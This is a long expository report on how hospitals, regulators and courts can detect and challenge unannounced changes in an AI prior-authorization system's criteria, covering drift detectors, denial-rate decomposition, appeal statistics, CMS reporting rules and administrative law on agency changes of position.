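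Larkfield's model writes its assessments before it gives a score, but it may not base the score on them. *Explicit State Elicitation Is Not Enough* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar design with 40 scenarios, each in four versions that called for different decisions. Requiring two models to write an intermediate finding made no significant difference to their accuracy, while giving them the correct finding raised accuracy by 7 points for one model and 12 for the other. The models thus responded to findings they were given, but this doesn't show that they based their decisions on the findings they wrote themselves. Larkfield could check this in its own system by changing one assessment from "met" to "not met" and seeing whether the score falls.

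A test for changed criteria should not ask the system for reasons it isn't normally asked to give, because the request can change its decisions. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), where models chose between risky options, most chose more rationally when asked for a one-sentence explanation. They were often less rational when asked for a longer mathematical explanation than when asked for the short one.

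### Looking inside the model

Interpretability research studies a model's internal calculations instead of its output. A common tool is the probe, a small program trained to read a fact, such as the age of a therapy note, from the numbers inside the model as it processes a file. A probe can show that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. The same gap appears in models' behavior. *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) found that among 13 language models, those that recognized the same evidence could rely on it very differently in their final judgments.

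A stronger method is activation patching. An analyst runs Mrs. Dunne's file twice, first with a note 10 hours old and then with one 40 hours old, and copies some of the system's internal numbers from the first run into the second. If the score rises as though the note were fresh, those numbers carry the note's influence on the decision. This method could show where an unwanted influence enters, or uncover one that no vignette was designed to test, such as sensitivity to the hospital's name.

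Both methods require access to the model's weights, which Larkfield doesn't have. A deployer that runs an open-weight model could use them if it had kept the old weights. But the internal numbers of two versions don't necessarily correspond, so a probe trained on the March model may not work on the April one. The analyst can repeat patching on each version separately and compare how much the note's age moves the score in each. A one-fact edit measures the same quantity without access to the weights.

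## Monitoring live decisions when the mix of cases also changes

Replay and vignette tests require putting chosen cases through the system, which hospitals, patients' groups and regulators usually can't do with Larkfield's. They see only its real decisions, or totals drawn from them, and the mix of patients changes from month to month. Larkfield also needs to monitor its live decisions, because its vendor could change the model between replay tests.

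### Changes in the cases and changes in the right answer

Machine learning researchers describe such a stream with two probabilities, $P(X)$ and $P(Y \mid X)$, where $X$ is the facts of a case and $Y$ is the right answer. In covariate shift, $P(X)$ changes but $P(Y \mid X)$ doesn't, as when a flu season brings more requests for general weakness. In concept drift, $P(Y \mid X)$ changes. For example, if a new surgical technique let most hip-fracture patients go home safely, the same facts would call for a different decision. *What Changed?* (Oda, 2026) calls these two kinds of change virtual and real drift, and some authors use "concept drift" for both.

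Larkfield's problem is a change in its own decisions, $f_c(x)$, which neither term describes. Most drift detectors are designed to tell engineers when to retrain a model, on the assumption that the model stays fixed while the world changes, so they track the inputs or the error rate. When Larkfield's engineer told the model to treat outdated records as missing, the incoming files stayed the same, so an input monitor would have detected nothing. An error monitor can also miss such a change, because a system can become more accurate overall while it starts denying every patient with a two-day-old note.

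### Detectors that count errors

The review *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) identifies methods based on error rates as the largest group of drift detectors. To see how three of these methods work, suppose a panel of physicians tells Larkfield after each decision whether it was right, and the error rate suddenly rises to 20% after a long time at 10%.

The Page-Hinkley test, which goes back to work by the statistician E. S. Page in 1954, adds up how far each result is above the average. Let $x_i$ be 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one, $\bar{x}_i$ the average so far, and $\delta$ a small tolerance. The running sum is

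$$m_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t}(x_i - \bar{x}_i - \delta)$$

The test raises an alarm when $m_t$ climbs more than a chosen threshold above its lowest earlier value. With a tolerance of 0.02, $m_t$ falls by 0.02 per case on average while the error rate stays at 10%. Once the error rate reaches 20%, $m_t$ rises by about 0.08 per case, so with a threshold of 20 the alarm comes after about 250 cases.

The Drift Detection Method (DDM) tracks the overall error rate $p_t$ and its standard error $s_t = \sqrt{p_t(1-p_t)/t}$. It remembers the values $p_{\min}$ and $s_{\min}$ from the moment when their sum was lowest, and signals drift when

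$$p_t + s_t \geq p_{\min} + 3s_{\min}$$

The Drift Detection Method (DDM) issues a warning at two standard errors and signals drift at three. If the error rate rises after 1,000 cases, DDM needs about 240 more to signal drift. If it rises after 10,000 cases, DDM needs about 640 more, because the longer record of good performance dilutes the new errors. *Recurring Concept Meta-learning for Evolving Data Streams* (2019) describes this loss of sensitivity over long periods.

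ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, avoids that problem by forgetting old results. It keeps a window of recent results and tries different ways of splitting it into an older and a newer part. If the two averages differ by more than

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{n_0}+\frac{1}{n_1}\right)\ln\frac{4n}{\alpha}}$$

it signals drift and drops the older part. Here $n_0$ and $n_1$ are the sizes of the two parts, $n$ is their total and $\alpha$ is the false-alarm setting. With 1,000 results in each part and $\alpha = 0.05$, the averages must differ by 11 points, so ADWIN would not yet notice a rise from 10% to 20%. It would need about 1,600 new results. Common implementations use a tighter limit and react sooner.

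All three require information on whether each decision was right. *Concept Drift and Covariate Shift Detection Ensemble with Lagged Labels* (2020) criticizes existing detectors for assuming that this information arrives immediately. If Larkfield's panel could review only 40 decisions a month, reviewing the 240 cases that DDM needs would take six months. Oda tested a detector that normally found a change after 1,300 records. It took 2,300 records when the information arrived 1,000 records late, and 3,300 when it arrived 2,000 records late.

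If Larkfield denies a stay in a nursing facility and the patient goes home, nobody learns how she would have done there. Even a fall at home wouldn't prove that she had met the criteria.

These detectors also performed poorly when Oda gave them every answer immediately. He generated streams of 20,000 records, some with a change halfway through. At its default settings, DDM raised an alarm in 80% of the streams in which nothing had changed. ADWIN missed 60% of the cutoff changes, the type closest to Larkfield's new limit on old notes. A detector that monitored only the inputs missed every change in the rule.

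### Monitoring with few labels or none

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, use disagreement among models in place of correct answers. They train a model whose last layer can produce many slightly different versions of its predictions, and measure how strongly these versions disagree with the main one on familiar cases. After deployment, unusually strong disagreement on new cases raises an alarm. The method can detect when patients have become harder for the model to judge, but its guarantees depend on assumptions about how the cases have changed. It also requires a specially built model, and Larkfield rents its model from a vendor. Most importantly, the method is designed to detect new kinds of patients that an unchanged model handles badly, not prompt edits.

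*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines a few human answers with many from another model. Suppose the other model checks 10,000 of Larkfield's decisions and flags 8% as wrong. Physicians check a separate random sample of 200 and find 12% wrong, while the other model flags only 9% of the same sample. The other model therefore seems to undercount errors by 3 points, and the corrected estimate is $8 + (12 - 9) = 11\%$.

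The monitor raises an alarm only when the error rate has clearly risen by more than a tolerance that the user sets. It limits the risk of a false alarm over the whole monitoring period without assuming anything about the other model's accuracy. Zhang and colleagues say that methods that use no human answers rest on assumptions that are difficult to validate. But their monitor averages errors over the whole period since it started, so a late change can take a long time to show. After six months at 10% and one month at 20%, for example, the average is only 11.4%.

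Oda's own detector is easier to adapt to changed criteria. It trains two classifiers to guess whether a record comes from the earlier or the later period. One sees only the facts, and the other also sees the outcome. If $Z$ is the period, the information that a record gives about it splits into two parts:

$$I(Z; X, Y) = I(Z; X) + I(Z; Y \mid X)$$

The first term measures how much the facts have changed. The second measures how much change the outcome adds once the facts are known, and it is zero if the relation between facts and outcomes hasn't changed.

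Oda used correct answers as the outcomes, but Larkfield could use its own decisions, which it knows immediately. Files with a two-day-old therapy note, for example, arrive in both March and April, but the system approved them in March and denied them in April, so only the decision reveals which month a file dates from. The second term would therefore rise above zero even if no physician had judged a case.

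In 40 runs on generated streams, Oda's detector had no false alarms and missed no changes, though it took 500 to 1,650 records to react. Oda also rebuilt a competing method, *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025), which distinguishes changes in the relation between facts and outcomes from extreme changes in the facts. His version of *WATCH* reacted to sharp changes in the rule within 34 to 51 records, but it missed three of five moved cutoffs. Because Oda tested his own version under his own conditions, these results may understate what the original can do.

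Oda's detector reports "incomparable" if the two periods have almost no cases in common. If Larkfield took over a plan whose members were mostly stroke patients, its old decisions on hip fractures would be little help in judging whether it had become stricter. The method also depends on recording every fact that matters. If April's patients were healthier in ways that the data don't capture, their extra denials would look like a change in the criteria.

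### Separating case mix from stricter decisions

Outsiders rarely have individual files, but they may have denial rates for groups of patients. In 1955 the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a way to split the difference between two overall rates into a part due to the mix of groups and a part due to the rates within them. If group $g$ has share $w_g$ and denial rate $r_g$ in the first period, and $w'_g$ and $r'_g$ in the second, then

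$$R' - R = \underbrace{\sum_g (w'_g - w_g)\,\frac{r_g + r'_g}{2}}_{\text{case mix}} + \underbrace{\sum_g (r'_g - r_g)\,\frac{w_g + w'_g}{2}}_{\text{within groups}}$$

This formula shows how the denial rate on Larkfield's dashboard could be 12% in both June and a later month even though patients in both groups had become more likely to be denied.

| | Share in June | Denied in June | Share later | Denied later |
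|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hip fracture | 80% | 5% | 95% | 10% |
| General weakness | 20% | 40% | 5% | 50% |
| All requests | 100% | 12% | 100% | 12% |

The within-group part is $5 \times 0.875 + 10 \times 0.125 \approx 5.6$ points. The case-mix part is $0.15 \times 7.5 - 0.15 \times 45 \approx -5.6$ points. Larkfield became stricter, but the shift toward hip fractures exactly canceled the effect on the overall rate.

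The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published figures for three types of post-acute care, which allow the same calculation for real insurers. The table shows changes from 2019 to 2022, in percentage points.

| | Change in overall post-acute denial rate | Within types of facility | Mix of facilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealthcare | +14.1 | +14.0 | +0.1 |
| CVS | +1.8 | +2.6 | −0.8 |
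| Humana | +3.8 | −1.3 | +5.1 |

Skilled nursing alone contributed 9.3 points of UnitedHealthcare's increase. CVS's overall rate understates how much its denial rates rose, because a larger share of its requests were for skilled nursing, where denials are less common. Humana's overall rate rose even though its rates for skilled nursing and inpatient rehabilitation fell. Its requests had shifted from skilled nursing toward the two types of facility with much higher denial rates.

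The within-group part measures strictness only indirectly, because it also reflects differences between patients in the same group. If the patients who requested skilled nursing in 2022 were healthier than those in 2019, the calculation would count the extra denials as a change within the group. Using smaller groups, such as hip-fracture patients over 80 who live alone, reduces this problem but leaves fewer cases in each group. A regulator can therefore use the result to choose which files to read, but not to establish why the insurer denied the requests.

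### How an overall rate hides a change

UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for post-acute care rose from 8.7% to 22.7%. If this care made up 2% of an insurer's requests and nothing else changed, the overall denial rate would rise by only

$$0.02 \times (22.7 - 8.7) = 0.28 \text{ points}$$

The 2% is an assumption, but the result is close to the 0.3-point rise in UnitedHealthcare's actual overall rate. Such a small rise would not have stood out from ordinary fluctuations. The overall rate for Medicare Advantage, for example, fell from 7.4% in 2022 to 6.4% in 2023 and rose to 7.7% in 2024, according to KFF.

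A monitor should therefore track each service separately, and important subgroups within it, such as nursing home residents or requests that a particular contractor handles. But more tests produce more false alarms. An insurer that tests 200 services every month, with a 5% false-alarm rate for each test, will get about ten false alarms a month even if nothing changes.

A stricter cutoff reduces false alarms but misses smaller changes. For a service with 300 requests a month and a long-run denial rate of 8.7%, a cutoff with a 5% false-alarm rate triggers an alarm when the denial rate rises by about 2.7 points. To keep the chance of any false alarm among all 200 services near 5%, the cutoff must be a rise of about 5.7 points. This stricter cutoff would still catch a jump to 22.7%, but it could miss a rise of 4 points for months. Larkfield could use the sensitive cutoff to choose services for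 a replay test and the strict one to pause a release.

The Senate subcommittee's staff recommended that CMS audit insurers whose denial rates rise notably, and suggested a fixed yearly increase as a trigger. Such a trigger would work better if applied to each type of facility separately than to post-acute care as a whole, where Humana's rate rose because its mix of requests changed. It would also need a minimum number of requests, because the denial rate for a service with 20 requests a year can easily rise or fall by 10 percentage points by chance.

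### What appeals can and can't show

KFF reports that patients or providers appealed 11.5% of Medicare Advantage denials in 2024, and that insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of those. If every reversed denial was wrong and every upheld one was right, then at least $0.115 \times 0.807$, or about 9%, of all denials were wrong. Nobody appealed the other 88.5%, so the true share could be anywhere from 9% to 98%.

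A random sample of denials gives a much better estimate than appeals do. The Senate report cites a federal review which found that 13% of the prior authorization requests denied in 2019 met Medicare's coverage rules. That year, insurers reversed more than 80% of the denials that patients or providers appealed. An appeal can include new documents, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is a good reason not to apply the reversal rate to all denials.

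An insurer's appeal and reversal rates can both fall, and so appear to improve, when it becomes stricter. Suppose Larkfield denies 1,000 requests, patients appeal 100 of the denials, and Larkfield reverses 80. It then adopts a stricter reading of its criteria, which adds 500 denials. Most of the newly denied patients assume that their paperwork was at fault, so only 20 appeal, and 10 win. Across all 1,500 denials, the appeal rate is 8%, down from 10%, and the reversal rate is 75%, down from 80%.

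Both rates also depend on the appeal process. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that large insurers reversed 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage in 2025, 47% in Medicaid plans and 43% in plans on the federal insurance marketplace. Only Medicare Advantage automatically sends upheld denials to outside review, which may explain part of the difference. The share of denials that patients or providers appealed in 2024 ranged from 1.6% at Kaiser to 19.9% at CVS. In Pennsylvania, NAIC counted 3,156 internal appeals and more than 2.1 million denied claims of all kinds, or about one appeal for every 680 denied claims.

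Appeals are still useful as leads. If Larkfield suddenly starts reversing many denials over old therapy notes, someone should read a random sample of denials on that ground, including those nobody appealed.

### When hospitals stop asking

Hospitals learn what an insurer will approve. If they stop sending requests that they expect to fail, a stricter rule can raise the denial rate for a few months, and then the rate can fall back even though the rule still applies.

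Suppose Larkfield receives 1,000 requests a month and denies 120. Of these requests, 100 rely on therapy notes that are one to three days old, and Larkfield approves 90 of those. When it starts rejecting all such notes, denials rise to 210, or 21%. Within a few months, hospitals are obtaining fresh notes for 60 of these patients each month and no longer submitting requests for the other 40. If the 40 are typical of the group, Larkfield now receives 960 requests a month and denies 116, or 12.1%. The denial rate is almost back to the original 12%, but 36 patients a month who would have been approved no longer appear in the data. An outsider could notice this by tracking approved stays per 1,000 members, which would fall by about 4%.

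A federal experiment provides some evidence for this kind of adaptation. In January 2026, traditional Medicare began requiring prior authorization for certain services in six states, and encouraged the contractors that review the requests to use AI. *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use*, from the University of Minnesota, describes a study that compared these states with the rest of the country. Over the first six months, steroid injections for back pain fell by 15% and the other targeted services by about 20%. Use of services that the government had planned to include but left out did not decline, so a general trend is an unlikely explanation.

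For the injections, the reduction shrank from about 21% in the first quarter to 9% in the second. Doctors may have learned how to meet the requirements, or the new process may have started to run more smoothly. The study doesn't show whether the care patients missed was necessary. Because it measured the effect of introducing prior authorization, it is only indirect evidence about what happens when an insurer silently tightens an existing rule.

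The number of requests can also change for other reasons. Some insurers run "gold card" programs, which exempt doctors whose requests they nearly always approve. If an insurer denies 73 of 1,000 requests and then exempts doctors who account for 300 requests and 6 of the denials, it will deny 67 of the remaining 700. The denial rate rises from 7.3% to 9.6%, although the criteria are the same and fewer requests are denied. UnitedHealth Group started a national gold card program and cut the number of services that need approval in 2023 and 2024, so its later denial rates are hard to compare with earlier ones.

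Comparisons between insurers have the same weakness. According to KFF, UnitedHealth Group denied 12.8% of requests in 2024 and Humana denied 5.8%. But UnitedHealth received 1.0 requests per member and Humana received 2.2, so each denied about 13 requests per 100 members.

### What insurers now have to publish

Since March 2026, Medicare Advantage plans and several other kinds of federally regulated insurers have had to post the previous year's prior authorization figures on their websites. CMS's *Prior Authorization Metrics Reporting* lists the required figures, which include the shares of standard and urgent requests approved and denied, the share of standard requests approved after appeal, and average and median response times. Each insurer must also list the services that need approval. Someone who saved this list every year could see when an insurer extended prior authorization to more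 services.

In 2025, the largest Medicare Advantage insurers denied between 5% (Elevance) and 17% (UnitedHealth Group) of standard requests. But each rate combines all medical services except drugs over a whole year, so it can hide a change in post-acute care, just as the older overall rates did. Insurers don't have to report their reasons for denials or the number of requests. KFF points out that a reported approval rate of 0% for appeals could mean either that every appeal failed or that nobody appealed.

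The new data can also suggest changes that didn't happen. KFF's average denial rate for Medicare Advantage was 7.7% for 2024 and 12% for standard requests in 2025. The earlier figure counts every request equally, while the later one covers only large insurers and weights them by enrollment. Weighting by enrollment gives more influence to insurers with few requests per member, which tend to deny a larger share. If UnitedHealth and Humana had equal membership, their combined rate for 2024 would be 8.0% weighted by requests and 9.3% weighted by enrollment, for the same decisions.

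In July 2026 CMS told insurers that it expects them to include the underlying counts, though it still doesn't require them to. A rule that CMS proposed in April 2026 would make the counts mandatory and standardize the calculations. According to KFF, the rule would not require separate figures for each type of service.

CMS is also preparing to collect much more detailed data from Medicare Advantage plans. *Service Level Data Collection for Initial Determinations and Appeals* (2025) announced a voluntary pilot for 2026, with all plans expected to take part in 2027. Every quarter, plans would report each case's service code, diagnosis codes, decision and main reason for denial, as well as whether they had applied internal coverage criteria and whether an outside vendor had taken part. With these records, CMS could calculate the Kitagawa split for each service and diagnosis, and check whether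 a rise in denials began when a vendor became involved.

The draft form for coverage decisions has no field for whether the plan used AI or which configuration was in force, and its reasons for denial are broad. "Lack of medical necessity" could cover an unstable patient, a daughter who lives nearby or an old therapy note. CMS might therefore see that Larkfield was denying more hip-fracture patients but not that it now interpreted "recent" differently. Hospitals and patients may see even less, since CMS has said only that it "will consider ways to publicize the data".

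## What the law requires when a public agency changes its criteria

Suppose a public agency, rather than Larkfield, decides who gets nursing-facility care, using the same software and published criteria. An engineer edits the prompt, and the system starts rejecting therapy notes more than a day old. Mrs. Dunne's hospital could challenge the denial of her care under rules that mostly don't bind private insurers.

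Federal agencies must follow the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946, and states have similar statutes. The APA requires courts to set aside agency decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". It also requires an agency to publish most binding rules in draft and consider public comments before adopting them, a process called notice-and-comment rulemaking. The Constitution adds a right to fair procedure, known as due process.

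### The change-in-position doctrine

An agency may change its policies, but three Supreme Court cases set conditions. The Federal Communications Commission had long declined to punish broadcasters for a single passing swear word. It then dropped that exception and applied the stricter policy to two awards shows. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), the Court upheld the change because the Commission had openly acknowledged and explained it. An agency doesn't have to prove that its new policy is better than the old one, but it may not depart from a policy silently.

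*Encino Motorcars v. Navarro* (2016) concerned service advisers at car dealerships. For more than thirty years the Department of Labor had treated them as exempt from overtime pay, and dealers had set wages accordingly. The department reversed itself in 2011 with almost no explanation, so the Court refused to defer to the new regulation.

In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020), the Supreme Court set aside the department's decision to end a program that gave protection from deportation to people brought to the country as children. It did so partly because the department had not considered how participants had come to rely on the program. Even if the department was right that the program was unlawful, it should have considered easing the transition, for example with a longer phase-out.

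The U.S. Supreme Court's *Food and Drug Administration v. Wages and White Lion Investments, L. L. C* (2025) combines these cases into two questions:

1. Did the agency change an existing policy?
2. If so, did it show that it knew it was changing position, and did it give good reasons?

Under the second question, the agency must also consider "serious reliance interests", meaning the plans people made because of the old policy.

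A change that nobody at the agency noticed fails the awareness requirement almost by definition. The agency can't easily fix this in court, because judges generally consider only the reasons an agency gave when it acted. Its lawyers might later think of a good reason for a one-day limit on therapy notes, but it would come too late. The engineer's note about stale paperwork would help only if it showed that someone with authority knew the limit was moving from three days to one.

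Reliance would be a weaker argument for the hospital than it was for the dealers in *Encino*. The dealers had relied on the old policy for decades, while the hospital's discharge planner had only a year of approvals to rely on.

The first question would be the hardest for the hospital, because it must show that a policy existed and that it changed. The food and drug lawyer Ralph Hall infers in *Food and Drug Administration v. Wages & White Lion Investments, L.L.C.* that the change must be material, although the Court did not say so explicitly. He also points out that the way an agency applies its powers always fluctuates somewhat. A few flipped decisions would therefore probably not be enough to show a material change.

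### How the FDA's criteria for e-cigarettes moved

The 2025 case shows how hard the first question can be to answer, even when internal documents suggest that an agency tightened its criteria. By law, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must reject a new tobacco product unless the maker shows that selling it would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health". The agency has to weigh the smokers who might switch to the product against the young people who might take it up.

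More than 500 companies applied to sell over 6.5 million e-cigarette products. Two of them, Triton and Vapetasia, made liquids in flavors such as "Killer Kustard Blueberry". When the FDA denied their applications, they argued that it had changed its criteria after they applied. The dispute over scientific evidence turned on these documents:

| Date | Document | Evidence the FDA would accept |
|---|---|---|
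| June 2019 | Public guidance | Long-term studies not required; other valid evidence could be enough |
| July 9, 2021 | Internal memo | Lack of a randomized trial or a long-running study of users is a "fatal flaw" |
| August 17, 2021 | Internal memo | Other study designs also count if they are reliable |
| August 25, 2021 | Internal decision | Withdraws the August 17 memo |
| Soon afterwards | Denials | A trial, a long-running study or other "robust and reliable" evidence |

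The companies suspected that the FDA had secretly applied the "fatal flaw" test. The agency had withdrawn the more lenient memo just before it denied their applications, and it kept rejecting every application for a flavored product long afterward. The FDA replied that neither memo had played any role in its reviews.

The Court accepted this reply under the presumption of regularity, under which courts assume officials acted properly unless a challenger makes a strong showing of bad faith. The companies had not made one. The uniform denials were ambiguous evidence, because they could have resulted from a secret rule or from the published standard if every application was weak.

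The companies also complained that the FDA had told them they could choose which products to compare with their own, then faulted them for not comparing fruit and candy flavors with tobacco flavors. The Court agreed that the guidance had never specified this comparison. But the FDA had stressed the appeal of sweet flavors to young people and the importance of comparisons, so the Court saw the requirement as a natural extension of the earlier guidance rather than a reversal. The companies' own applications contained such comparisons, which suggested they had understood what the FDA wanted.

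The third complaint was about device type. In 2020 the FDA had said it would focus enforcement on flavored cartridges, but it later denied authorization to flavored liquids for refillable devices too. The Court found no change, because the agency had never promised to spare other products. It added that any change would have been justified, since young people had moved from flavored cartridges to flavored disposable devices.

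These rulings favor agencies whose published criteria are vague. The agency in Mrs. Dunne's case promised only to require "recent" records, so it could argue that the new one-day limit merely defines that word. If it had promised to accept notes up to three days old, the limit would clearly be a change. The hospital's best response would be to cite the agency's past decisions. In *Encino* the Court treated the abandonment of a long-standing practice as a change, so a year of approvals based on two-day-old notes might establish an unwritten policy.

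### Marketing plans and harmless error

The companies did better on their fourth complaint, which concerned marketing plans. The FDA had urged applicants to submit plans describing how they would keep their products away from minors, and had called the information "critical" to its review. It then decided not to evaluate the plans "for the sake of efficiency", because no plan it had seen had reduced the risk enough. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that this was an unlawful change of position, and the FDA did not contest that finding in the Supreme Court.

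The FDA argued that the error was harmless because it had later read similar plans from other companies and still denied their applications. The Fifth Circuit had rejected this argument, holding that an error is harmless only if the law required the agency to reach the same result. The Supreme Court found that test too strict and said that a court need not send a case back when the error clearly had no bearing on the procedure or the decision.

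But the Court suggested that the FDA's test might be too lenient. Courts normally return a case to the agency even when they see a strong possibility that it will decide the same way again. The Court didn't decide when an error requires returning the case, and sent that question back to the Fifth Circuit. *Recent E-Cigarette Decision Leaves Unanswered Questions* (The Regulatory Review, 2025) notes that the Court gave the Fifth Circuit little additional guidance.

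In June 2025 the companies asked the full Fifth Circuit to hear new arguments on the remaining issues, according to Mealey's *E-Liquid Companies Prepare New FDA Challenge After Partial High Court Loss* (2025). The court had probably still not ruled in August 2026, when one of its panels discussed the case at length in another e-cigarette dispute and cited no later ruling in it.

Other courts have mostly sided with the FDA. In *Drip More LLC v. U.S. Food & Drug Administration* (Huie, 2026), the Ninth Circuit ruled that the FDA's failure to consider a marketing plan was still harmless after the Supreme Court's decision, because the company had not shown how its plan differed from measures the FDA already considered ineffective. Five other appeals courts had reached similar results before the Supreme Court ruled. The Eleventh Circuit disagreed in a case where the company had proposed product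 tracing and protection against counterfeits.

An agency accused of silently changing its AI system might likewise offer a replay test as evidence that the old configuration would also have denied the request. This would not help the agency in Mrs. Dunne's case, because the old configuration would have approved her request 72% of the time.

### Two limits on the doctrine

The Supreme Court also left open whether the doctrine applies to nonbinding guidance. It had usually applied the doctrine when an agency abandoned a position it had taken more formally, such as in a regulation. In the e-cigarette case neither side raised the issue, so the Court assumed without deciding that the doctrine covers guidance. The question matters for AI systems because agencies often put detailed criteria in manuals and online guidance. If the doctrine doesn't cover such documents, an agency could reinterpret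 "recent records" in its manual with much less explanation.

The other limit concerns changes in how an agency interprets a statute. In *Centro de Trabajadores Unidos v. Bessent*, immigrant groups challenged the tax agency's agreement to give taxpayers' addresses to immigration authorities. They argued that the agency had reversed its view of what the law allowed without explaining why. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled against them, finding that the statute clearly allowed the sharing and that sending the case back for an explanation would therefore be "a useless formality".

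The D.C. Circuit's ruling relies on *Loper Bright* (2024), in which the Supreme Court told judges to interpret statutes themselves instead of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading. Some lawyers wondered whether the ruling had undermined the change-in-position doctrine more generally. Reed Shaw, a lawyer at Governing for Impact, argues in the Yale Journal on Regulation's *The Change-in-Position Doctrine After Centro de Trabajadores (D.C. Cir.)* that it did not. He reads the ruling as covering only cases where the statute itself settles the question. If a statute requires an agency to set "reasonably necessary or appropriate" safety standards, for example, the agency still has to explain a change in what it considers appropriate.

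Shaw's reading fits the court's reasoning and would protect most people affected by silent changes in criteria. For example, no statute sets a maximum age for therapy notes, so the agency would still have to explain a new limit.

The D.C. Circuit also agreed that the groups had not identified a final agency action, which the APA requires before a court can review a decision. An edit to a prompt might not count as one. The hospital would therefore be safer challenging Mrs. Dunne's denial than the edit behind it.

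### When an unannounced criterion becomes a rule

An agency that passes the change-in-position test may still have broken the law if it should have used notice-and-comment rulemaking. The Supreme Court declined to decide whether the FDA had to use that procedure for its comparison with tobacco flavors. In August 2026, two appeals courts gave opposite answers within nine days of each other.

In *Drip More*, the Ninth Circuit held that the FDA could develop the requirement while deciding individual applications. It relied on *SEC v. Chenery Corp.*, a 1947 Supreme Court decision that generally lets agencies make policy either by rule or case by case. The tobacco statute does not remove that choice.

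The Fifth Circuit reached the opposite conclusion in *NicQuid, L.L.C. v. Food & Drug Administration* (2026). Late in the case, the FDA had added to the court record two internal memos from October 2022, which showed that its leadership had decided to hold menthol products to the same standard as fruit and candy flavors. The court looked at how the agency acted in practice rather than what it called the standard. The court concluded that the standard was a binding rule because it applied to an unlimited group of future applicants, it left reviewers no real discretion, and officials had developed it as general policy before applying it to anyone.

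The Fifth Circuit also noted that the FDA had denied applications for more than a million flavored products and approved only a handful. The Supreme Court had refused to infer a secret change of position from uniform denials, but the Fifth Circuit used similar evidence to show that a known standard was binding.

Keller and Heckman, the law firm that represented the companies, explains in *Fifth Circuit Vacates FDA PMTA Denials, Reinforces APA Limits on Informal Adjudication* that the ruling doesn't bar the FDA from considering such comparisons, and that the agency can adopt the same standard through the proper procedure. The ruling also doesn't allow the products to be sold. Tobacco Law Blog's *Fifth Circuit Finds FDA's Flavored ENDS PMTA Standard Requires Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (2026) predicts that the FDA will appeal.

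If the Fifth Circuit's approach survives, it could apply to many AI systems. A prompt that makes a model treat any note older than a day as missing applies to every future applicant, and an engineer wrote it before their cases arrived. If reviewers rarely overrule the model, the prompt also leaves little discretion. A higher routing threshold would be harder to challenge on this ground, because it only sends more requests to people who can still approve them. A vendor's update differs from both because no official at the agency developed the new standard.

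Even a proven failure to use notice and comment doesn't guarantee a remedy. In a case about the FDA's decision to remove Ozempic and Wegovy from its drug shortage list, the Fifth Circuit held that any such failure was harmless.

### Medicare's stricter rule and the ban on secret law

Medicare has a broader notice requirement. In 2014 officials posted a spreadsheet of payment figures based on a new way of counting patients that reduced payments to hospitals that treat many poor people. The government argued that it was only interpreting the statute, and the APA exempts interpretations from notice and comment. In *Azar v. Allina Health Services* (2019), the Supreme Court held that this exemption does not apply to Medicare. Under the Medicare Act, the government must use notice and comment for any statement of policy that changes a "substantive legal standard" governing benefits, payment or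 eligibility, except for national coverage determinations.

The Court did not fully define "substantive legal standard." A new rule that therapy notes expire after a day could qualify, because it affects who receives a benefit. But someone would also have to identify a statement of policy. A spreadsheet was enough in *Allina*, and a written instruction in a prompt might be too. A shift that appears only in the pattern of a model's decisions would be harder to describe as a statement of policy.

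The Freedom of Information Act requires agencies to publish general rules and policies in the *Federal Register*, the government's daily journal, and to make available staff manuals and instructions that affect the public, even if no one requests them. An agency generally can't use unpublished material of this kind against someone who didn't know about it. The Supreme Court has said the aim is to prevent "secret law".

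In *Morton v. Ruiz* (1974), the Bureau of Indian Affairs had denied aid to Ramon Ruiz, who lived about 15 miles from his tribe's reservation, because its internal manual limited the aid to people living on reservations. The Supreme Court held that the Bureau could not rely on an eligibility rule it had never published. An unpublished one-day limit on therapy notes would raise the same objection.

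It is less clear whether an agency must publish the prompt itself. A prompt instructs a model rather than staff, although it may serve the same purpose as a manual. The Act also exempts confidential business information, so a vendor might object to releasing a prompt it wrote. The agency could avoid much of this dispute by publishing the criterion in plain language and keeping the technical wording private.

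### Due process and benefits algorithms

Due process most strongly protects people who already receive a public benefit. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court required New York to give welfare recipients notice of its reasons and a hearing before cutting off their payments. Under the more flexible test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts weigh the person's interest, the risk of a wrong decision, the value of extra safeguards, and the government's interest, including cost.

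An agency must also give fair notice before it penalizes someone. When the dispute over swearing on television returned to the Supreme Court in 2012, the Court set aside the Commission's findings against the broadcasters because the Commission had not given them fair notice of its stricter policy before the shows aired. The Commission had explained the new policy well enough to keep it, but could not apply it to broadcasts that aired before the policy.

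Courts have applied these principles to algorithms. Idaho used a formula to set budgets for the care of adults with developmental disabilities. When some budgets fell sharply, the state at first refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret. In 2015, in *K.W. v. Armstrong*, the Ninth Circuit upheld an order blocking the cuts because the state's notices did not adequately explain them. In 2016, a federal judge found that the formula itself violated due process. The state had discarded most of its historical records as incomplete or unreliable and built the formula from the small part that remained.

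Until 2016, nurses in Arkansas used their own judgment to decide how many hours of home care a disabled person needed. That year the state switched to an algorithm that sorted people into groups based on their answers to a questionnaire and gave each group a fixed number of hours. Many people lost hours even though their health had not improved. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the state's supreme court upheld a temporary order against the algorithm because the department had probably not given the public proper notice of the new method. A trial judge later ruled the method invalid for the same reason.

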